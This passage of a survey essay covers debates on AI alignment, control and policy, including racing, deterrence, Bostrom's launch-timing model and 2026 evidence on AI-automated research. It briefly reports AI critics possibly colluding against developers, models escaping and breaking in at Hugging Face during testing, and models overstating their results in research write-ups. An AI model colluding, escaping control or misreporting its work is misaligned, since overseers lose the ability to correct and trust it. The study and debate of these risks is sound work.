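He doubts there is a safe level of ability in between. He argues that an AI that isn't clever enough to notice that its aims conflict with human ones probably isn't clever enough to do the job.

Christiano answers that checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field. Many people can follow a proof they could never have found. If developers can judge an AI's proposals on their merits, they don't have to trust its motives. When the proposals are too complicated to judge directly, developers could train a second AI to find faults in them and reward it for objections that hold up. The two AIs might have strong reasons to cooperate against their developers, but the training would select for critics that expose flaws.

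The safety of adapting step by step depends on the quality of the checks. Suppose that one alignment proposal in five has a serious flaw and that reviewers catch nine flaws out of ten. The chance that a flawed proposal gets through is then 2% at each step (0.2 × 0.1), and the chance that at least one gets through in ten independent steps is about 18%. If reviewers catch 99 flaws out of 100, the ten-step chance falls to about 2%. A later check may still find a missed flaw, so the dangerous flaws are those that also disable the later checks, such as a training method that leads the next system to deceive its reviewers.

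Christiano himself lists reasons why the checks could fail. An AI that learns from human judgements will also learn people's mistakes. Some harmful actions have no recognisable effects for many years, and by then the world may be too complicated for people to judge. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, but no comparable method can check that an alignment method will work on a system that doesn't exist yet.

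Christiano still worries about institutions. Companies can make valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failure won't force them to solve it in time. He thinks this makes "the institutional problem vastly harder", but affects the scientific problem much less. He also considers refraining from building powerful AI a difficult policy problem, because it requires a kind of international coordination that has often failed even when the temptation to cheat was much smaller. He and Yudkowsky hold similar views on the need for joint action.

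### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, disagree with Yudkowsky much more deeply. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) treats AI as a powerful general-purpose technology like electricity. They expect it to transform economies and societies, but over decades. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

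*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) restates the thesis as a claim about cause and effect: AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and a long chain of events separates deployment from the invention of a new capability. Calling AI "normal" doesn't mean that its effects are minor or predictable. The guide divides the chain of events into four stages. The examples below come from a talk Narayanan gave under the same title as the essay.

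| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods and capabilities | Large language models | Unsolved research problems |
| Innovation | Companies turn capabilities into products | An AI code editor | A capable model is not yet a useful product |
| Early adoption | Individuals learn to use the products | People making simple apps with AI | Habits change slowly |
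| Adaptation | Organisations, laws and ways of working change | Extreme personalisation of software | Many parties have to change together |

The last two stages together make up diffusion, the spread of a technology through society. Use can lag far behind capability. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, hardly anyone was using OpenAI's "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, nearly a year after their release. That changed when GPT-5 began to switch to them automatically. Adaptation can take far longer. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay.

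The argument doesn't assume that AI research will stall. When GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor told new supporters that neither a weak product launch nor a breakthrough should determine whether they agreed with the argument. They don't think self-improvement would change much either, because many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the system. If a model redesigns its own software, that won't retrain a hospital's staff or change the law on who is liable for a wrong diagnosis.

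Their argument about safety is separate, and they say a reader can coherently accept either argument without the other. They think people can control AI without aligning it, by limiting what it can do and supervising how organisations use it. They expect this kind of control to make up more and more of human work, and they write that achieving it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

#### Why they prefer resilience to worldwide control

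Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, meaning the ability to absorb harm and respond to it quickly, partly because people are bad at predicting what a technology will do to society. Few observers foresaw that chatbots would draw some users into delusions, while the election manipulation that many had said was imminent had not happened by September 2025. A government that can't predict which harms will occur does better to prepare for many kinds than to try to prevent them all.

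Narayanan and Kapoor developed the argument after the journalist Derek Thompson discussed their essay in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), says that Thompson, like many readers, finds their framework useful for economics but is unconvinced about safety. It contrasts resilience with nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous AI out of most people's hands. Nonproliferation relies on a single chokepoint, so it offers little protection once a model leaks or a secret project succeeds. Resilience spreads defences across society. If software companies fix their security flaws, for example, an AI hacker has fewer flaws to exploit, no matter who built it. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if governments don't invest heavily in resilience, they will end up having to take extraordinary measures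 that are more burdensome and less effective.

Resilience works best against harms that the defenders survive. A bank can learn from each of a thousand attempted frauds, but nobody could learn from losing control of a superintelligence that went on to kill everyone. The preference for resilience in "AI as Normal Technology" therefore depends on its claim that such a system is not a realistic prospect. "AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that it can see only so far ahead. It draws a comparison with people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have foreseen computers, and it does not claim to know what comes after the world it describes.

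AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this argument by predicting that within two to ten years, AI will enter a loop of self-improvement and become capable enough to overturn most claims about what AI cannot do. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts that the effects may arrive gradually "at first", but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

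#### Which of their premises 2026 supports

The economic half of the argument has held up better than the safety half. Even Favaro and Clark at Anthropic expect slow institutions to set the pace of change for most people. But the barriers are much lower inside an AI company, which can use AI for its own research without waiting for other organisations to adapt. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the AI community was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. By December 2026, AI was doing a growing share of the research at the leading companies, which makes that judgement harder to defend.

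The break-in at Hugging Face also casts doubt on Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that risks arise when people deploy AI, because the models responsible were still being tested. The models' escape makes control look harder than the 2025 guide suggested. Yet Hugging Face contained the intrusion itself, using the kind of defence that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. That is good evidence for resilience against a limited attack, but it can't show how the same defences would fare against a far more capable AI.

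### How gradual change could become irreversible

Most of these arguments assume that people will be able to correct problems that build slowly enough for them to see. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this assumption could fail even without a sudden leap in capability or an AI that plots to seize power. People would gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state until they could no longer get it back.

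Their argument starts from why economies, governments and cultures serve people at all. They do so partly because of laws and votes, and partly because they need people to run them. Employers pay wages because they need workers, and governments depend on taxpayers, officials and soldiers who might refuse to cooperate. Culture has so far spread mainly through people, so ideas that ruined everyone who held them tended to die out. If AI can do all this work better and more cheaply, these systems will need people less and have less reason to look after them.

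States that live on oil revenue offer a partial precedent, because a government that doesn't need taxes from its citizens can more easily ignore them. Norway shows that this isn't inevitable. It had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them since, which suggests that protections work best if they are in place before the money arrives.

Ordinarily, people can use one system to correct another, as when voters elect a government that regulates powerful companies. Kulveit and colleagues fear that this would stop working because people would lose influence over all the systems at once. Companies that grew rich on AI labour could lobby to weaken the rules, and AI-produced media could change what voters want. Aligning each AI system with its owner wouldn't solve the problem, because an AI that faithfully serves a company will help it replace its staff if competition rewards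 it.

No single step has to look dangerous. A ministry that lets AI draft its regulations can return to human drafters the following year if the results are poor. After twenty years, though, few people may remember how to do the work, and human drafters may be far too slow to deal with AI-run companies. The ministry could have turned back in any year, but doing so became harder over time.

An invented example shows why a society might never take the chance to adapt. Suppose 100 organisations can each gain 3 points by handing their decisions to AI, but each handover lowers the score of all 100 by 0.05 points because humans lose influence. An organisation that acts alone gains 2.95 points. If all of them do it, each gains 3 points and loses 5, ending up 2 points worse off. The example has the same structure as Bostrom's Type-2b vulnerability.

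The gradual disempowerment argument weakens the claim that humanity gets only one try, because people would get thousands of chances to change course, and a partial success would still be worth something. A country that kept human judges, for instance, would still have them if it later wanted to reverse other changes. But the argument makes coordination more important, because no developer could remove the danger by building its AI carefully. A race to superintelligence involves a handful of frontier developers and the states behind them, whereas preventing gradual disempowerment would require restraint from a large share of the world's employers and governments for decades.

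Kulveit and colleagues describe a mechanism but don't measure how far it has gone. The mechanism depends on AI replacing people in nearly every role that gives them influence. If people remain valuable alongside AI, or if laws spread the ownership of AI widely and reserve important decisions for humans, institutions would still face much of the pressure to serve people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control in roughly this way, but they call their view as much a prescription as a prediction. An organisation that keeps people in charge may lose to a faster one that doesn't, unless both have to follow the same rules.

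## The views that a worldwide agreement would do more harm than good

Rules that bind every developer and government need somebody strong enough to enforce them. Some people who expect superintelligence soon think that this enforcement, or the delay it brings, would be worse than the danger it is meant to prevent. Some would let a trusted country win the race, and others would have rivals deter one another with threats. Others object mainly to a world authority over AI, or to a pause during which people would die whom superintelligent medicine could have saved.

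### Letting a trusted country lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early and influential case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and warned that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). If he is right, an agreement that slows the leading democracy would mainly help an authoritarian rival catch up.

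The Trump administration took up the same language. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls victory imperative for the United States and its allies. Earlier that year, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters of the ban warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The ban never became law, but Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, treats it as the extreme form of a belief, now spread around the world, that countries must give up safety rules to win.

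Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have made a similar case, arguing that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing the most powerful AI first. Amodei still held a version of this view when he called for a slowdown in 2026, since his plan was to seek agreement within democratic countries before turning to authoritarian ones.

Even a short lead could matter a great deal if an intelligence explosion began. At the three- to fivefold speed-up MacAskill expects, the six-month American lead estimated by Scher and colleagues would equal 1.5 to 2.5 years of progress at today's rate.

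The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to build AGI isn't in the interest of even the country most likely to win. They define AGI as AI agents that match the most competent people in every field of thought. They start with the payoffs that the case for racing implies and then change them in three steps. The payoffs are invented numbers, and only their order matters.

| What the payoffs take into account | Neither races | You race alone | Both race | Only your rival races |
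|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| The dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubts that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| The benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, racing pays better whatever the rival does, so the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma.

The payoff when both race is lower in the second row because a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, and alignment would prevent only one of them. A country that fears defeat might start a preventive war. The winner might use an obedient AI to dominate everyone else. If AI could locate an enemy's nuclear submarines, each side might believe that the other was about to disarm it.

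A race also leaves less time for safety research. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with AI systems at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them. Much of this research consists of tests that show when a system is too dangerous to build or release, which are of little use to a country that has decided not to stop.

In the third row, the payoff for racing alone is lower. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first country to build AGI would automatically gain a decisive strategic advantage, since it might need a large lead over its rivals. A rival could also close the gap by stealing the finished model, and in 2025 AI companies could not reliably stop a well-resourced state from doing so. Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A country that gives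 up safety rules for such a short-lived lead still lacks them once the lead is gone.

A gap in test scores is an imperfect measure of a strategic lead, and an intelligence explosion might widen the gap faster than a rival could close it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a country would also be most likely to lose control of its AI during an intelligence explosion, in which case no country would have the advantage.

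In the last row, the payoff when neither country races is higher, because countries that cooperate can share safety research, check on each other and reduce the risk of war. The best choice then depends on what the rival will do. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 5*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Holding back is better when *p* is more than one third.

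The argument depends heavily on this last step, because with the payoffs in the third row, a country still never does worse by racing, and it does better if its rival races too. Only the gains from cooperation make holding back the better choice, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't estimate how likely governments are to cooperate. They also take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

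They make a good case that a country can rarely be certain its rival will race, and that preparing to race may make the rival do so. In 2025 they saw little sign of an all-out race between states: governments were investing little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. Those who argue for racing treat the rival's decision as fixed, but the rival bases that decision on what it sees the other side doing.

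### Deterrence instead of a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that neither racing nor a voluntary halt would work. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They say rivals would respond if the United States ran a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They expect a voluntary halt to fail because armed forces want some of the capabilities, such as hacking, that would trigger the halt. Without a way to verify compliance, each side would also suspect the other of continuing in secret.

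Hendrycks and colleagues expect something like the nuclear standoff to develop instead. A state that tries to build superintelligence could lose control of its AI and endanger every other state, or keep control and dominate them. Either way, its rivals have reason to stop the project, and Hendrycks and colleagues think that sabotaging an AI project is much easier than protecting one. A state that understands this will expect its attempt to fail and so won't make it. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

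States have considered preventive action of this kind before. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. It did not act, and China tested its first bomb in 1964, so the precedent is better evidence that leaders consider such action than that they take it.

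Deterrence depends on rivals being able to find and stop a state's superintelligence project, and on the state knowing that they can. Suppose a state values a monopoly on superintelligence at 100 and the project costs 20. If rivals have a 90% chance of disabling the project, the state can expect to lose 10 by trying (0.1 × 100 − 20). If they have only a 50% chance, it can expect to gain 30 (0.5 × 100 − 20).

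Deterrence has a clear advantage over a treaty because nobody has to negotiate it. It could also restrain leaders from taking enormous risks. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would accept a chance of 10% or more of losing control if the alternative were losing to a rival.

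Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that deterrence might slow a race and give researchers more time, but they doubt that it would be stable, partly because of the difficulty of detection. A large data centre is hard to hide, but better algorithms and chips will gradually let developers do the same work with fewer machines in more places. A state might then miss a rival's dangerous project, or mistake a harmless one for a threat and attack it.

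It is also unclear what should count as a bid for dominance. A nuclear launch is a distinct event, whereas AI improves all the time, and the same data centre can serve ordinary customers or train a superintelligence. For deterrence to work, rivals would have to agree roughly on which projects are intolerable, and each would have to know the other was willing to act. Threats would not deter a government that didn't believe them or thought superintelligence was far away.

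Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry most about escalation. As AI projects become better protected, perhaps with the help of AI, states may no longer be able to interfere with them quietly. The only remaining threat might be a missile strike on the territory of a nuclear power. A race could also lead to nuclear war, and they don't claim to know which path is more dangerous.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on this point. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate if attacked, so neither side has to strike first. Under the AI version, a state has to strike first, based on its judgement of where its rival's research will lead. If that judgement is wrong, the strike could start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent.

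To lower these risks, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states make clear in advance what they would treat as a provocation, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody mistakes an ordinary AI service for a bid for power. AI inspectors might one day examine a rival's code and report whether it broke the rules without revealing any secrets. As a precedent, Hendrycks and colleagues cite the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained open to retaliation.

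Most of these measures are themselves agreements between rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues don't want the standoff to last for decades, and they expect the fear of sabotage to push states towards openness and verification. Their strategy is better understood as a way to pressure states to reach an agreement than as a substitute for one.

### The fear of a world authority

An organisation able to stop AI development everywhere would have extraordinary power over everybody. Such power concerns governments that want to protect their own freedom of action, and the United States rejected centralised global governance of AI at the United Nations in September 2025. It also concerns Bostrom, although his vulnerable world hypothesis is a well-known argument for stronger global governance.

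*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause could backfire. For example, governments might build a strong apparatus to enforce it, making the world more totalitarian. Tight enforcement everywhere would also prevent AI development from continuing in any country, so a temporary ban might become permanent and humanity would never get the benefits. With loose enforcement, development would continue in secret or in the least cooperative states. A national ban that exempted the armed forces would move the most powerful AI out of public view and make a coup easier.

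A ban could become permanent without anyone choosing that. Bostrom compares the people in charge to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait a little longer. He thinks competition would usually prevent endless delay, but an international body with wide discretion over timing would have no competitors.

A ban would probably need more control over time. MIRI's treaty would let anyone keep 16 chips unmonitored, and a banned training run on those chips would take about two years. If efficiency tripled every year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, then after ten years the same chips could produce an equally capable model in under 20 minutes. Inspectors would then have to watch ordinary computers, or governments would have to stop research that improves algorithms, as MIRI proposes. Either option would intrude further into people's lives than counting the chips in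 large data centres.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has proposed a way to avoid this choice. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he argued for speeding up defensive technologies that do not need a central authority to run them, such as better cybersecurity and protection against pandemics. If attacks become harder, the world has less need for an authority that can prevent them all. This resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience, but Buterin takes the danger from superintelligence much more seriously.

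How far this could work depends on whether defenders can keep up. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that defenders can do so in the areas that concern them most. An engineered virus can spread much faster than scientists can develop a cure. Power grids and water systems often run software whose flaws go unfixed for years, sometimes because the operators cannot switch it off or because the company that made it no longer exists. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that frequently updated products, such as web browsers, are easier to defend. Investment in defence could reduce the damage that criminals or weak AI systems do, but it is hard to know what defence would be enough against a superintelligence.

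The fear of a world authority also applies to a world without an agreement, where one state could win the race to superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state with a monopoly on superintelligence could use AI surveillance to create an "unshakable totalitarian regime". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include world domination by the winner among the main dangers of a race. A democratic winner might be less likely to abuse its position, but nobody would be strong enough to stop it if it did. Under a treaty between the United States and China, each would at least have the means to resist the other.

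The fear of tyranny is therefore a much stronger objection to a permanent ban that covers everyone than to a short, limited one. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. If American and Chinese projects were almost level, he thinks both countries might suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that their biggest AI centres were idle.

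### The deaths that a delay would cause

Bostrom's main argument in the same paper is that people are already dying. About 170,000 die every day, and nearly everyone alive today will be dead within a century unless medicine changes radically. He therefore compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will certainly die without the operation. He rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette.

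His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. World life expectancy is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so people have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that an aligned superintelligence would hold everybody's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of roughly 1,400 more years (1 ÷ 0.0007). If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

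(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

A launch would raise life expectancy for any risk *x* below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The threshold is high because the assumed gain is large. If superintelligence raised the average from 40 years to only 60, the threshold would be about 33%.

#### How long to wait

A real decision would also involve timing, because safety research might make a later launch less dangerous. Bostrom's second model assumes that this research removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk each year. Waiting has a cost, since about 2.5% of people die each year before they can benefit. It is worth continuing to wait as long as the fall in risk adds more to life expectancy than those deaths take away. Rearranging his formula shows when to stop:

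launch once the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the current yearly death rate (1/40), *m*₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is the speed of safety progress. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the formula gives 19%. A risk that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years to fall to that level.

The next table applies the formula to a starting risk of 50%. The last two columns add a discount rate of 3% a year, which means that people care less about years of life further in the future.

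| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Launch at a risk of | Wait | Launch at a risk of, with discounting | Wait, with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | 44% | Never launch |
| 0.1% | 93% | None | 43% | 142 years |
| 1% | 69% | None | 37% | 29 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 15% | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 3.2% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

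Without discounting, very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an earlier launch. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves little while people continue to die, so the best choice in the model is to launch immediately despite a high risk. If it is very fast, the risk becomes small within a year or two and there is no reason to wait longer. The longest waits occur at intermediate rates of progress, when research steadily reduces the risk over years.

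Discounting lowers the risk worth taking in the model because most of the benefit lies in the distant future. At 3% a year, a moderate and ordinary rate, a year of life fifty years from now counts for less than a quarter as much as one today. The 1,400 years are then worth about 33, and the 40 years about 18, so the highest risk at which launching immediately is better than never launching falls from 97% to 44%. If progress is slow, an early launch is no longer best when the starting risk is 50%, although it still is when that risk is 20%.

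Bostrom makes several other adjustments. If life after superintelligence would be better as well as longer, people should launch sooner. They should wait longer if they dislike gambling with their lives. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, since people who are old or seriously ill cannot wait for better odds.

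#### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

In a more detailed model, Bostrom separates the time before anyone can build AGI from the time between building it and using it widely. He expects safety research to be most productive just after the first AGI exists, because researchers could then examine the system itself instead of guessing what it will be like, and could use it to help with their work. He imagines some weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, and then diminishing returns.

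He therefore advises developing AGI quickly and then pausing before deploying it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. If developers can also test the system, the length of the pause should depend on the results, with an earlier launch if the system keeps passing and a later one if it keeps failing. Amodei reasons similarly that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because models were then too weak to be worth studying.

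The advice to hurry first and slow down later is hard to follow in a race. Bostrom writes that the leading developer's advantage is a few months, so a developer that paused for a year or two would lose the lead unless its rivals paused as well. The plan therefore needs competitors to reach an agreement just when each has the most to gain by going first. It also assumes that researchers can safely study a system that may be powerful enough to deceive them, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

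#### Whose lives the model counts

All these results count only people alive today. Bostrom leaves out future generations, whose loss would be the largest part of the harm from extinction on many moral views, including the one he took in much of his earlier work. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct. He also denied that the 97% figure is an "acceptable" level of risk. The figure indicates only when a launch would raise life expectancy under the model's assumptions, and he writes in the paper that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

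Even slight concern for future people makes the best wait before launch much longer. One reader reworked the model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for later generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait rose from 8 months to 11 years. The risk at launch would then be about 6% instead of 19%, and people could still expect to live for about another 1,000 years.

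Other readers objected that the model leaves out alternatives, such as research on ageing that doesn't need superintelligence. Bostrom does consider this possibility and agrees that it could justify a much longer wait. He writes that it might make sense to postpone AGI for 50 years if people became confident that decline with age would slow by 90% within five years. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although it could change his results more than many of the factors he models in detail.

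The mathematician Olle Häggström makes a broader attack in *Full speed ahead!*. He calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom publish an argument for haste and then disown the recommendation. The charge is partly unfair, since Bostrom states the restriction in his subtitle and repeats it in the text. But one of his tables is headed "Acceptable AI-risk", and his abstract says that high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting". A policymaker who read only those parts would draw the conclusion that Bostrom disclaims.

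Häggström also thinks the model is wrong to count only years of life, because people care about other things too, including what happens after they die. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring everybody's consent would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch a superintelligence.

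In 2018, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn answered the problem of consent by proposing that everyone who bears the risk should get a share of the gains. This is reasonable if the launch succeeds, but a share of the gains can't compensate people if the launch kills them.

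## How fast the change is coming, and whether failures can still be corrected

Yudkowsky and Soares expect early signs to be misleading, with little time to discover the mistake. Christiano and MacAskill expect failures to appear early enough to fix, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to have decades to adapt. The speed of change and the quality of warnings are separate questions, since Christiano expects useful warnings even if the final change takes only months. The events of 2026 provide some evidence on both.

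### How much of AI research AI can do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, about 46% of the research tasks that staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. It also found that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and some used as much as $23,000.

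Doubling an agent's success rate can more than double the time it saves. Suppose, for illustration, that a task takes a researcher three hours, that giving it to an agent and checking the result takes 20 minutes, and that the researcher has to do the whole task if the agent fails. Delegating saves about 12% of the researcher's time at a success rate of 23%, and about 35% at 46%. The saving nearly triples because the 20 minutes spent delegating and checking stays the same.

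Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so part of the improvement may come from choosing them better. Short tasks also leave out the hardest part of research, which is deciding what to try. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested this more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method and still did not fully solve the task.

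*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article on a website about AI as a normal technology, argues that most tests of automated research cover only narrow tasks whose results are easy to check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had agents do all the engineering on two unpublished research questions. The researchers who had done the original work rejected both results.

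These findings are compatible. Agents can do a great deal of short, checkable work at OpenAI and still be poor at inventing methods. A simple formula shows how much this limits the overall speed of research. If AI takes over a fraction *f* of the work and does it *k* times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*)

If AI does half the work of research, research can go at most twice as fast, even if AI does its share instantly. The limit rises to 10 times as fast at 90% and 100 times as fast at 99%. OpenAI's 46% can't be used directly in this formula, since it covers only tasks of a certain length that staff chose to delegate. But the formula helps explain why people interpret the same evidence differently. The remaining human work limits the overall speed-up for a long time, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, and most of the acceleration comes when the last of that work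 is automated. A modest speed-up at 50% automation is therefore weak evidence that the speed-up will stay modest.

### Whether progress has already sped up

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, found signs of a faster pace in OpenAI's own records. OpenAI had published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all scored on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. Loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after the trend changed in February. One year of progress at the new rate would have taken about seven years at the old one. Standard scaling laws, which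 predict how loss falls as training runs grow, would have suggested a slowdown.

The size of the break depends on how METR fits the trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10 times faster. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI took the measurements. Mowshowitz doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), but notes that OpenAI admits its code sample was small.

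A real break could also have a more ordinary cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI applied a backlog of human ideas and unused computing power within a few months, and AI need not have contributed much. gw does not insist that this happened, but thinks any other explanation has to be better than this one.

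Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Mowshowitz observes that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models improved a great deal in that time. Those gains came mainly from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for completing tasks such as writing working code. Pretraining loss does not depend on that stage at all, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Two indexes that combine many tests of ability, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no break in early 2026. METR's researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use long written reasoning, which the tests allow but the loss figures don't measure.

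Anthropic's models show a smaller acceleration at a different time. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR thinks AI probably caused much of that acceleration but has no decisive evidence. A blogger offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's sped up by about as much in late 2025. Perhaps both companies got a one-time boost from the same technique at different times. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's boost, because the agents weren't yet good enough in 2024.

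Direct estimates of productivity are no firmer. METR (2026) cites self-reports that AI makes researchers two to four times as productive, but both reports that contain these figures advise great caution. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as many lines of code with one model's help, but more code does not mean proportionally more research. The effect on progress also depends on which type of research AI automates. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training about 12 times as efficient, while better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. If this also holds for large models, an AI that only designs better models would speed up the part of the research that has improved efficiency less.

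AI is clearly doing more research, and some measures of progress have accelerated. No measurement yet separates AI's contribution from that of better training methods, more computing power and a backlog of human ideas. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, think the debate about an intelligence explosion rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments would help most. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure, which is a reason not to delay those experiments.

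### Forecasts that differ by decades

Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind in November, and in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Ege Erdil of Mechanize gave longer estimates in a debate that Patel published two weeks later. The Forecasting Research Institute collected the longest estimates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) (superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events).

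| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | November 2026 | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% likely before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
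| Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it happens this century |
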